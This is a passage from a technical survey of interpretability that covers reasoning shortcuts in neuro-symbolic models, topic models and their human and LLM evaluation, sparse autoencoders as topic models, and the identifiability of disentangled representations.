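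Shortcuts don't matter if people only need correct actions under the original rules, but they do if anyone reads the explanations, because the car may stop for a pedestrian and report a red light as the reason. Shortcuts also make it risky to reuse the network. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving it to an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If the network had swapped pedestrians and red lights, the ambulance would drive on when there were pedestrians in the road. Formal verification might not catch this, because a proof that the car always stops when the pedestrian symbol is true doesn't guarantee that it stops for actual pedestrians if the symbol responds to something else.

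### Removing the shortcuts

One remedy is to predict each concept separately from its own part of the input. Suppose one network receives only the image of the traffic light and another receives only the image of the road. Each network can map the true yes or no to its output in 4 ways, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible combined maps. When there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, both networks must output "no", or the car would stop for no reason. When there is only a red light, the first network must output "yes", because nothing else would stop the car. For the same reason, the second must output "yes" when there is only a pedestrian, which leaves only the correct map.

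This depends on both the training data and the rule. If every training photograph with a red light also showed a pedestrian, the first network could always report "no" and the car would still stop when it should. For the rule "exactly one of the two is true" (XOR), 16 of the 256 maps preserve every label. Separate reading reduces these to two, the correct map and one that reverses both values.

Another remedy is to label some of the concepts. If people label both concepts in every photograph that shows only a red light, the network has to identify that situation correctly, and the number of maps falls from 27 to 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9.

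Training on several tasks that share concepts can also help. Suppose the network also has to learn the ambulance's rule, that only pedestrians stop the vehicle in an emergency, and the system's input includes whether there is an emergency. A red light alone now leads to a different action from a pedestrian, so the network can no longer confuse the two. It can still confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian and a red light together, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 maps.

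These counts cover only networks that read each situation in one fixed way. A network could also hedge, for instance by giving 0.5 to "only a red light" and 0.5 to "only a pedestrian". Bortolotti and colleagues show when it is safe to ignore such mixtures. Their identifiability theorem makes three assumptions:

- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the correct output.
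- Hedging between combinations that lead to different outputs never makes the model more confident in its answer than committing to one of them.

Under these conditions, if there are no fixed shortcuts, every model that fits the training distribution as well as possible has learned the intended concepts. This holds whether people supply the rules or the model learns them. This strong guarantee assumes unlimited data and perfect training, however, and few realistic tasks are likely to have no fixed shortcuts.

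The problem is much harder when the model also has to learn the rules, because it can then combine wrong concepts with wrong rules that compensate for them. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. For the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 is odd, they count 64 shortcuts if the rules are fixed and about 100,000 joint shortcuts if the model has to learn them.

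Some differences between the learned concepts and the true ones are harmless and don't count as shortcuts. Without labels, the learned concepts have no names, so the model may put them in a different order or reverse their values, as long as its rules undo the change. A person can still work out which learned concept corresponds to which true one.

### How often models take shortcuts

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, by Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), provides a standard way to study the problem. The suite, called rsbench, contains arithmetic, logic and driving tasks known to have shortcuts. Most come with programs that generate new data, including combinations of concepts missing from training. Its metrics also work for concept bottlenecks and ordinary networks, whose concepts the suite extracts with TCAV.

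One of the suite's tools, countrss, counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a model, which is useful because accuracy on the task can't reveal them. For instance, if the training data for adding two digits cover every sum, the only shortcut is to read the digits in the wrong order, and having the model read each digit separately removes it. In a variant called MNAdd-EvenOdd, the two digits in each training pair are either both even or both odd, and shortcuts still remain when the model reads each digit separately.

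In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues compared models on one task without shortcuts and two with them. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Each cell gives the output score, then the concept score. None of the models had concept labels.

| Model | Sum of two digits | Is the sum odd? | Scenes of 3D objects |
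|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules supplied | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.43 | 0.99 / 0.25 |
| Concept bottleneck, inference layer learned | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.09 | 0.99 / 0.19 |
| Probabilistic logic, rules learned | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.22 |

The sum task has no shortcuts when the models process the digits separately, and in that setting all three learned the right concepts from the outputs alone. On the other tasks, their outputs were almost as good or better, but their concepts were mostly wrong. Models often merged several digits into one concept, which can still give correct outputs. For example, a model that only has to predict whether a sum is odd can treat all even digits alike.

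Bortolotti and colleagues also trained bottlenecks without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one, then tested them on those pairs. A model could do well in training by reducing each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second from the first. This gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for two digits of the same parity, but −1 for the missing pairs.

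| Supervision in training | Output F1, familiar pairs | Output F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Outputs and rules | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Outputs and concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Outputs, concepts and rules | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Supervising the rules here means training the inference layer on true concepts paired with correct outputs. Concept labels alone were not enough, and ordinary bottlenecks could have the same problem. Even when a model detects every concept correctly, its inference layer may have learned a pattern that holds only in the training data.

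Bortolotti and colleagues tested three popular remedies that need no labels: making the model reconstruct its input from the concepts, spreading its predictions more evenly over the available concepts, and training it to give similar results for altered versions of the same image. None improved the concepts or the rules, although the third did stop models from merging different digits.

### Anchoring symbols with prototypes

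Prototypes can reduce the number of labels needed to supervise concepts. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) start from a few labelled images per concept, in some tests just one. The encoder turns these images into embeddings, and the average embedding becomes the concept's prototype. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, each has a name from the start.

The probability of a symbol depends on how close the new input is to its prototype. Suppose an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "red" and 3 from the one for "yellow", and these are the only options. The probability of "red" is then

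e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.88.

The reasoner uses these probabilities as usual. Training still rewards correct outputs, but resemblance to the labelled examples now also affects how the network changes.

The table gives concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog. The pretrained version first learned from the same labelled images and, on the first two tasks, more than 150 altered copies of them. Kand-Logic is the task of deciding whether pictures of coloured shapes share a pattern.

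| Task | Standard | Pretrained on labelled images | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even/odd digit sums | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA driving scenes | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On Kand-Logic, most of the improvement came from having labelled images at all, since pretraining did nearly as well as prototypes. Prototypes made a much larger difference on the digits, where Andolfi and Giunchiglia also compared them with other remedies. Combining two of these, spreading predictions evenly and labelling every image of a 4 or a 9, worked about as well as prototypes for DeepProbLog, with a score of 0.96. For Semantic Loss, the same combination reached only 0.31, while prototypes reached 0.98.

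The driving result is poor, even though people had labelled 21 concepts in each of 126 images. The improvement from 0.08 to 0.16 is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15), but prototypes made the model much less likely to merge different concepts.

On Kand-Logic, the score also fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. This is plausible for handwritten digits, but much less so for pedestrians, who may be far away or half hidden behind a car.

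In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) keep the prototypes but change how training uses the rules. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method needs a loss function designed for each task. The newer method, Soft-PNet, instead lists combinations that satisfy the rules. If two digits add up to 10, for example, it lists the nine pairs from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The prototypes score how well each pair fits the images, and training moves the network's predictions towards the pairs that fit best.

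Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with an earlier method that also searches through valid combinations but has no labelled examples. Soft-PNet raised digit accuracy from 27% to 96% on the even/odd sums and from 32% to 99% on small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits. The team also reran Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method with Semantic Loss. It was about as accurate as Soft-PNet on Sudoku and Kand-Logic, but reached only 85% on the even/odd sums, compared with 98% in the original paper. Its results varied widely because some runs still ended in shortcuts, so a good average doesn't guarantee that a particular trained model has the right concepts.

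Soft-PNet's performance depends on the quality of its list. When Galván-López and colleagues kept only one candidate solution for each Sudoku board, the F1 score for judging boards fell from 88.5% to 2.7%. Removing the prototypes instead lowered the score to 32.0%. Building a representative list may be difficult for tasks with complicated rules, and the team has not yet tested the method on driving scenes. For such scenes, extensive concept labels remain the safest option. In their 2024 benchmark paper, Bortolotti and colleagues call concept supervision the only general and reliable way to avoid reasoning shortcuts.

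## Telling concepts from topics

A topic's number measures something different from a concept's number, even when a reader has given the topic a label, such as "shoreline", that looks like the name of a concept.

### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The standard topic model, usually called LDA, comes from Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. It assumes an imaginary procedure for writing a document:

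1. Draw the document's topic shares θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. Draw the number of words.
3. For each word, pick a topic at random according to the shares, then pick a word at random from that topic's distribution over words.

The procedure doesn't describe how people write, but it assigns a probability to every possible document. Fitting the model means inferring the topics and shares that could plausibly have produced a given collection of documents. The analyst chooses only the number of topics. One common algorithm, Gibbs sampling, starts by giving every word a random topic. It then reassigns the words one at a time, favouring topics that are already common in the document and that already contain the same word elsewhere. Words that tend to occur in the same documents gradually end up in the same topic.

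Suppose the blackbird's caption is 70% a bird topic and 30% a shoreline topic. The word "reeds" has a probability of 0.002 in the bird topic and 0.04 in the shoreline topic. The probability that any given word of the caption is "reeds" is then

P(reeds) = 0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.0134

or about 1 in 75. The shoreline topic contributes 0.012 of this, so if "reeds" does appear, there is a 90% chance that it came from the shoreline topic.

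### What a topic share measures

LDA ignores word order. The captions "a black bird with a red wing" and "a red bird with a black wing" contain the same words, so LDA assigns them the same topic shares. A concept detector for "red wing" should detect one only in the first caption.

The shares also have to add up to 1. If someone adds three sentences about fishing boats to the blackbird's caption, the share of the bird topic might fall from 70% to 40%, even though the caption describes the bird just as fully. A concept score for "bird" need not change. A shoreline share of 30% means that the model attributes about 30% of the words to that topic, not that there is a 30% chance of a shoreline in the picture.

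Topics summarise what a collection is about, so a topic can be useful without affecting any prediction. Developers can also feed topic shares into a classifier, and Blei and colleagues reported results on text classification in their original paper. The topics then work much like the concepts in a bottleneck model, but they are harder to correct. A birdwatcher can change "red wing" to "no" and leave the other concepts alone, whereas lowering one topic's share means raising at least one other.

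### The word-intrusion test

For years, researchers judged topic models mostly by how much probability the models gave to the words of documents they had not seen. Researchers assumed that people could make sense of the topics. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested this assumption with a task called word intrusion.

"Reading Tea Leaves" took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. People then picked the word that didn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone can spot "apple". If the topic's own words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and with six words they are right about 17% of the time. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

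A companion task, topic intrusion, tested the topic shares assigned to each document. People saw a document's title and opening sentences alongside four topics, each shown as eight words. Three were the document's most probable topics, and the fourth was picked at random from those with a low share. People had to find the topic that didn't fit.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Eight online workers did each task. The correlated topic model, a variant of LDA that allows topics to occur together, generally had the best statistical fit, but people did worst on its topics. Models with better fit tended to score lower on word intrusion.

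The test itself may partly explain the correlated model's poor result. Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot, even if both topics make sense. But some topics were plainly mixed. One included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. Topic shares were easier to recognise for narrow subjects. People and LDA agreed well about the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly about the one on books, which covers history, science and commerce.

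### The dispute over automatic scores

Intrusion tests cost money and time, so researchers looked for a formula that could replace them. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often two words occur near each other in a large reference collection, compared with what chance would predict:

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

If two words each occur in 1% of passages and occur together in 0.1%, they appear together ten times as often as they would by chance. Their NPMI is log 10 / log 1000, or about 0.33. Unrelated words score 0, and words that only ever occur together score 1. A topic's coherence score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

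A 2014 study found that automated coherence scores correlated with human judgements, and developers largely stopped asking people to judge topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty papers on topic models built with neural networks. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none had tested this systematically with people.

Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 people per topic. A neural model called D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI. People found intruders somewhat more easily in D-VAE's topics, but they rated the words in LDA's topics as more related. In a simulation based on these data, about one in five of the significant differences in even the best automatic score did not appear in human judgements.

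One reason is that automatic scores favour obscure topics, whose rare words nearly always appear together. People said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for LDA, but only 70% for D-VAE. Human tests can also underrate a topic. Only 23% of people found the intruder in an LDA topic with words such as "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks", yet the topic accurately describes the newspaper's property listings. A topic can therefore capture a real pattern in a collection even if people don't recognise a category from its words.

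The mismatch can be larger in specialised fields. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and had philosophy students look for intruders. Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence on C_v, a measure related to NPMI, but the students found only 69% of its intruders, the lowest share for any model. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, but the students found 90% of its intruders, the highest share. Some models had easier intruders than others, but adjusting for this did not change the ranking.

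Coherent topics can still be near-duplicates. Prouteau and colleagues therefore added a test in which students see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two similar ones. Top2Vec did best, although the students often disagreed.

Researchers now use language models for much of the judging. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2023), Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues gave ChatGPT the 300 topics that people had judged for Hoyle and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlate with the human scores. The last column shows how well people agree with each other, which is roughly the best any method could do.

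| Task | NPMI | C_v | ChatGPT | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how related the words are | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Finding the intruder | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT's topic ratings came close to the limit set by how much people agree with one another. On the intrusion task, it found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but often in different topics. A language model's average intrusion score may therefore be close to people's even when its result on a particular topic is not. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) found that GPT-3.5's ratings missed subtleties in how people interpret topics.

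Coherent word lists also don't guarantee that a topic model sorts documents sensibly. When Stammbach and colleagues varied the number of topics, ratings of the word lists did not show which number best matched human categories. They got better results by having a language model label each topic's top ten documents and checking whether the labels agreed. In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that assesses the topics together with the topic model's description of each document.

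### Intrusion tests for neural-network features

The word-intrusion test needs only a ranked list of words, so researchers can apply it to any unit that produces one. A word embedding, for example, gives each word a list of numbers, and sorting the vocabulary by the number in one position gives the top words for that position. The intruder is a word that ranks low in that position but high in another. Prouteau and colleagues list four studies from 2012 to 2022 that assessed word embeddings with such tests. Several of them concerned sparse embeddings, in which most of a word's numbers are zero.

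Passing the test is fairly weak evidence that a unit represents a concept. The test covers only the inputs that activate the unit most, so a unit named "red wing" could pass while also responding moderately to berries and traffic lights. It uses single words without context, so units that respond to tone or style are less likely to pass. It also can't show whether the network uses the unit for anything.

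### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, apply the test to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions. They also argue that these networks are topic models in a mathematical sense. Their starting point is a version of LDA that generates an embedding, the list of numbers representing a whole document or image, instead of words. They call it the continuous topic model:

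1. Draw topic shares θ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions, which corresponds to the number of words.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic k according to the shares. Draw a direction close to that topic's average direction μ_k, and a positive strength from a Gamma distribution.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results and add some random noise. The sum is the embedding D.

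To get from this model to a sparse autoencoder, Girrbach and Akata make three assumptions:

- Many small contributions: the number of contributions grows without limit while each one shrinks, so that their total stays finite.
- Concentrated directions: every contribution from topic k points exactly along μ_k.
- Independence: once the shares are fixed, the total strength of one topic carries no information about that of another.

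With concentrated directions, all the contributions from topic k merge into a single number a_k, the topic's total strength. If W is the matrix whose columns are the topic directions, the embedding becomes

D = Wa + noise

which is how a sparse autoencoder's decoder rebuilds an activation vector from its feature values. The other two assumptions determine how probable each set of strengths is. The overall strength s = a₁ + … + a_K follows a Gamma distribution with shape κ and rate β. Girrbach and Akata then write a = sθ, so a document with an overall strength of 10 and shares of 0.7 and 0.3 has feature values of 7 and 3.

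The remaining step is to find the most probable strengths for a given embedding. This means minimising the negative logarithm of their probability, which is, up to a constant,

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ (1 − α_k) log θ_k

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the α_k are the settings of the Dirichlet distribution. If κ and every α_k equal 1, the last two terms vanish. Since no strength is negative, s is the sum of the absolute values of a, known as its L1 norm and written ‖a‖₁. This leaves

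‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β‖a‖₁

which is the training objective of an early type of sparse autoencoder. It penalises the sum of the feature values rather than the number of active features. For autoencoders that keep only the k largest values, Girrbach and Akata give a similar derivation with a fixed limit on active topics in place of the many small contributions.

### What the derivation depends on

The assumption of many small contributions is needed because the objective uses squared error, which suits smooth clouds of points. In Girrbach and Akata's simulation, embeddings made of 500 contributions form such clouds, while those made of 5 form clumps. The independence assumption excludes newer autoencoders with hierarchies of features, in which "blackbird" might be active only when "bird" is.

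Writing a = sθ is a loose step in the argument because it treats each topic's proportion of the overall strength as equal to its share in the document. That is a good approximation only if κ is large, but the L1 objective requires κ = 1. When κ = 1 and a document has two topics with equal shares, one of the two would supply more than three quarters of the strength about two thirds of the time.

The same objective follows from a simpler model without topics. If each feature value is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with rate β, and the embedding is Wa plus the same noise, the most probable values again minimise the squared error plus β‖a‖₁. The derivation shows that people can read a sparse autoencoder as a topic model, but the training objective doesn't force its features to be themes. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings also encode sentiment, style and document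 length, which the features may pick up.

### How good the topics are

The better evidence for the topic reading is practical. Girrbach and Akata trained sparse autoencoders with 3,072 features on embeddings from five text collections, including news stories, film reviews and tweets. They learned a word distribution for each feature from the documents where it was active, and merged features with similar words into the desired number of topics. The language model Phi-4 looked for intruders and rated each topic's coherence from 0 to 100. The table compares the average scores with those of the best of eight neural topic models on each measure.

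| Number of topics | Intruders found: autoencoder / next best | Coherence rating: autoencoder / next best |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.31% / 44.61% | 77.25 / 70.24 |
| 200 | 46.63% / 37.56% | 75.71 / 68.17 |
| 500 | 40.49% / 31.79% | 71.22 / 59.61 |

The autoencoder's lead is consistent, and language models agree well with people on this kind of rating. But the lead varies across collections. On a set of newsgroup posts, one of the other models had a better intrusion score at 200 topics and above. On three image collections, the autoencoder led on intrusion at 50 topics by only 42.57% to 42.30%.

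These scores are for merged groups of features, so they don't show that single features are coherent. Phi-4 also classified only 38% of the autoencoder's active topics as relevant to the document on average, compared with 29% for the best competitor. An active topic is therefore weak evidence of what a document is about, even if the topics describe the collection well. Girrbach and Akata used the topics to describe a collection of 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints, where domestic scenes became less common after about 1800 and landscapes more common in the 20th century.

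### Themes and steerable directions

Girrbach and Akata conclude that the features are themes that jointly explain an embedding, rather than directions for controlling a model. They suggest this is why steering with single features has often failed.

The derivation doesn't fully support that conclusion. The continuous topic model describes how an embedding could have arisen, but it doesn't include the later layers of a network, which determine what happens when someone changes the embedding. A direction could represent a theme and still change the output predictably. The paper's experiments measure topic quality, mostly on embeddings of whole documents, while steering usually changes a language model's activations as it generates text. Jørgensen and Hansen also got better steering results with carefully chosen features, which is evidence against a general rule.

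Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, use the same ingredients and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their method counts how often each sparse-autoencoder feature is strongly active in a document, then fits a topic model to these counts as if the features were words. Each topic is a distribution over features, and combining the features' directions gives a vector that steers a language model towards the topic. Zheng and colleagues report that this steers text effectively without lowering its quality. The result shows that themes can be steerable, although single features could still be poor controls, since each vector combines many of them.

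The method also makes topics easier to read, because each feature comes with a description. For Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America", ordinary LDA found a religious topic and two broad poetic ones. The feature-based version found topics on religion, historical and civic ideas, and race and cultural identity. These are still topics, since their shares of a poem add up to 1 and there is no rule for deciding whether a poem belongs to one.

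### Concepts with written criteria

*Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents a program, LLooM, that supplies such a rule. From a collection of hostile posts about women, the topic model BERTopic produced the topic "women, power, female". An analyst can't tell from this what the posts say about women in power. LLooM instead produced "Criticism of traditional gender roles", with a question for deciding which posts count: "Does the example critique or challenge traditional gender roles or expectations?"

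LLooM uses language models for most of its steps:

1. Distill: extract relevant quotations from each text and condense them into short bullet points.
2. Cluster: group similar bullet points from different texts.
3. Synthesize: for each group, propose a pattern that some of its members share, with a name, a criterion and one or two examples.
4. Score: apply each criterion to every text. The language model answers on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which the program converts to a number from 0 to 1.
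5. Loop: repeat the process for texts that match no concept, or only concepts so general that they match at least half the collection.

Unlike topic shares, the scores are independent, so a post can match several concepts or none. Analysts can also rewrite a criterion and rescore the texts. In one case study, a researcher narrowed "policy-related" posts to those that blamed a policy for a crisis, a distinction that would be hard to express as a list of probable words.

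In four test analyses, LLooM's concepts covered an average of 93% of the texts, compared with 77.7% for BERTopic, and LLooM produced twice as many high-quality topics. A run took about 14 minutes and cost $1.44, mostly for scoring. TopicGPT, another method from 2024, also has a language model generate topics and assign them to texts. Zheng and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs so many costly language model calls.

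An explicit criterion doesn't prevent mistakes, but it makes them easier to find, because a person can read a post and apply the same criterion. LLooM doesn't check whether its quotations are exact or its scores are correct, and a second run may produce different concepts. The original tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may well apply the criteria more accurately, but an analyst still needs to compare a sample of the scores with human answers.

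LLooM's concepts describe texts, and the method doesn't link them to the workings of another model. If a moderation system removes many posts that match "Criticism of traditional gender roles", the system may be responding to that criticism or to swear words that often accompany it. To find out, someone has to look for the concept in the system's activations, or change the posts and see whether the system's decisions change.

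## Telling concepts from disentangled factors

The shares in a topic model must add up to 1, so no share can change on its own. Researchers who work on disentangled representations want latent numbers that can change independently, each following a single generative factor, such as an object's hue or size. These numbers can look just like a list of concepts, and on pictures of simple shapes both approaches may produce a unit for "size". But in concept-based interpretability, people choose a concept and then label examples of it, while a disentangling method usually searches unlabelled data for factors that people name afterwards.

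*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) gives three reasons to avoid labels. People learn about factors of variation without them, labelling takes human work, and labels may be inconsistent or leave out factors that people find hard to identify. Factors that are hard to identify are also hard to name, which makes them awkward to use in explanations.

A factor is also a whole dimension, while a concept is often only part of one. For example, "hue" is a factor, and "red" is a concept that covers a range of hues.

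### How a variational autoencoder works

The standard tool for finding factors is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number, and the network then draws the number at random:

z = μ + σε

where ε comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder redraws the picture from these random values. Training maximises

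E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder redraws the picture x accurately. The second is a penalty on information. It measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) is from the standard Gaussian p(z), which for one latent number comes to

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every picture, the penalty is 0, but the number gives the decoder no information about the picture. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the number gives the decoder a lot of information about the picture, and the penalty is about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

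An ordinary VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE, introduced in *Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017), uses a larger value, which penalizes information in the latent numbers more heavily. In a precursor, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a model with β = 4 used five of its ten latent numbers to represent the factors of simple two-dimensional pictures, and the other five stayed uninformative. The model separated the factors well but not perfectly.

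*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains why penalizing information might separate the factors. A model that can encode only a little information does best by encoding whatever most improves the reconstructed image. For a small white shape on a black background, that is its position, since drawing the shape a few pixels off gets many pixels wrong. Burgess and colleagues gave a model the true factors and gradually raised the amount of information it could encode. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only position. It started encoding size at about 6 nats, followed by shape and rotation. Because a VAE adds noise to each latent number separately, it can encode two factors with different precision only by giving them different numbers.

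They also trained VAEs on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent variables, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. But the explanation depends on some factors mattering more than others. Horizontal and vertical position matter about equally, so the explanation doesn't show why the two variables should follow those axes rather than the diagonals. A high β also makes the reconstructed pictures less accurate.

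### Defining disentanglement with interventions

Correlations can't show whether a unit depends on only one factor. If red wings nearly always occur with black bodies, a unit that depends only on wing colour will still correlate with body colour. Marconato and colleagues therefore define disentanglement through interventions, which set a factor to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it.

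The factors themselves are disentangled if changing one directly never changes another. Repainting a black bird's wing doesn't change the colour of its body, so wing colour and body colour are disentangled even though they are correlated.

A representation is disentangled with respect to these factors if each unit has one factor that, once fixed, stops forced changes to the others from affecting the unit. To measure how far a unit falls short, one fixes a factor at a value, forces the others to various values and records the largest change in the unit's distribution. One then averages these largest changes over the values of the fixed factor. The average is zero only if none of the other factors affects the unit while that factor is fixed.

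This test needs pictures of unusual combinations, such as red wings on brown bodies, so researchers mostly use artificial images. The dSprites collection has 737,280 pictures, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can find disentangled factors in arbitrary unlabelled data. A simple case shows why. Suppose hue h and size s are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

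u = (h − s) / √2

v = (h + s) / √2

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The pair (u, v) therefore has the same distribution as (h, s). A decoder can undo the rotation before generating a picture, so it can produce the same pictures with the same frequencies from either pair.

But u and v each mix hue and size. For an object with h = 1 and s = 0, u and v are both 0.71, and raising the hue to 2 raises both to 1.41. The pictures are the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether the true factors are hue and size or u and v. A method that recovers one pair will be wrong if the data came from the other, no matter how many pictures it is given.

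By the theorem, any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be remixed in infinitely many ways that leave the distribution unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. The factors don't have to be Gaussian. For example, if hue and size are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair and convert back.

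Reasoning shortcuts have a similar cause, since several interpretations of the symbols can fit the same outputs. In both cases, identifying the right solution requires something beyond fit to the data. For disentanglement, this could be an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. The theorem doesn't rule out methods whose biases happen to match how real data are generated.

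Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out whether existing methods had suitable biases. They used six variants of the VAE, six penalty strengths, seven image collections and 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true factors.

The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky run with a bad penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

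Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably predict the scores, so people could not use them to recognise the lucky runs. Copying settings that had worked on another image collection did at least as well as picking a model at random in only 59.3% of trials. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the same team reports that it found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without supervision.

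A stronger penalty generally made the randomly drawn latent numbers less correlated. But people usually use the means of the distributions these numbers are drawn from as the representation, and the means tended to become more correlated in all but one of the variants examined.

Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed to learn a new task from the representation. Locatello and colleagues are cautious about this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

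Sparse autoencoders are similarly sensitive to the random seed, according to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026).

### What weak supervision adds

In practice, even the β-VAE sometimes involved supervision. Higgins et al. suggest choosing β with weakly labelled data or by inspecting the results, and a person who inspects them for readable factors is providing some guidance.

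A more systematic option is to show the model pairs of pictures that share a factor. Suppose two objects have the same hue, h = 1, but sizes of 0 and 2. In a correct representation, only the size number changes. In the rotated one, u goes from 0.71 to −0.71 and v from 0.71 to 2.12. A method that requires one number to stay the same for every such pair would reject the rotation.

*Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work proved guarantees for pairs where the model is told which factors match. A later method needs less information but has weaker guarantees. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists other forms of help, including the number of factors that differ between two pictures, labels for a few training pictures, and labels used only to choose among trained models.

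Stammer and colleagues train their own network on pairs of pictures. If two pictures share a colour, the network swaps their colour codes and then redraws both. If the colour code also contained size, the redrawn objects could come out the wrong size, so training favours codes that contain only colour. The codes are discrete because people find continuous latent numbers hard to read. The network can assign light blue and dark blue to the same code if the training pairs treat them as the same colour. The people who choose the pairs therefore decide which shades count as blue, much as they would when defining a concept.

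### Matching units to a person's concepts

After a model separates the factors, someone still has to name them. Marconato and colleagues describe naming as a game in which a person has a display of the model's units and one knob for each factor they understand, such as hue or size. If they turn the size knob and see one unit that responds to that knob and no other, they can call that unit "size". In practice, people usually run labelled pictures through the encoder and look for units that match the labels.

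The knob test checks how the encoder responds to changes in the world, which matters when someone reads the units to understand a new picture. A latent traversal works in the other direction, changing one unit's value to show how the decoder's output changes.

A name carries over safely if the unit meets two conditions. Write the value of unit j as

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

where G_π(j) is the factor assigned to the unit, N_j is random noise and μ_j is the function that connects them.

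- D1: while the assigned factor stays fixed, forced changes to the other factors don't affect the unit. Every factor that the person understands also needs at least one unit.
- D2: as the factor increases, the unit's average value either always rises or always falls.

A representation that meets both conditions is aligned with the person's factors. Several units may follow the same factor, since a person can trace each unit back to that factor.

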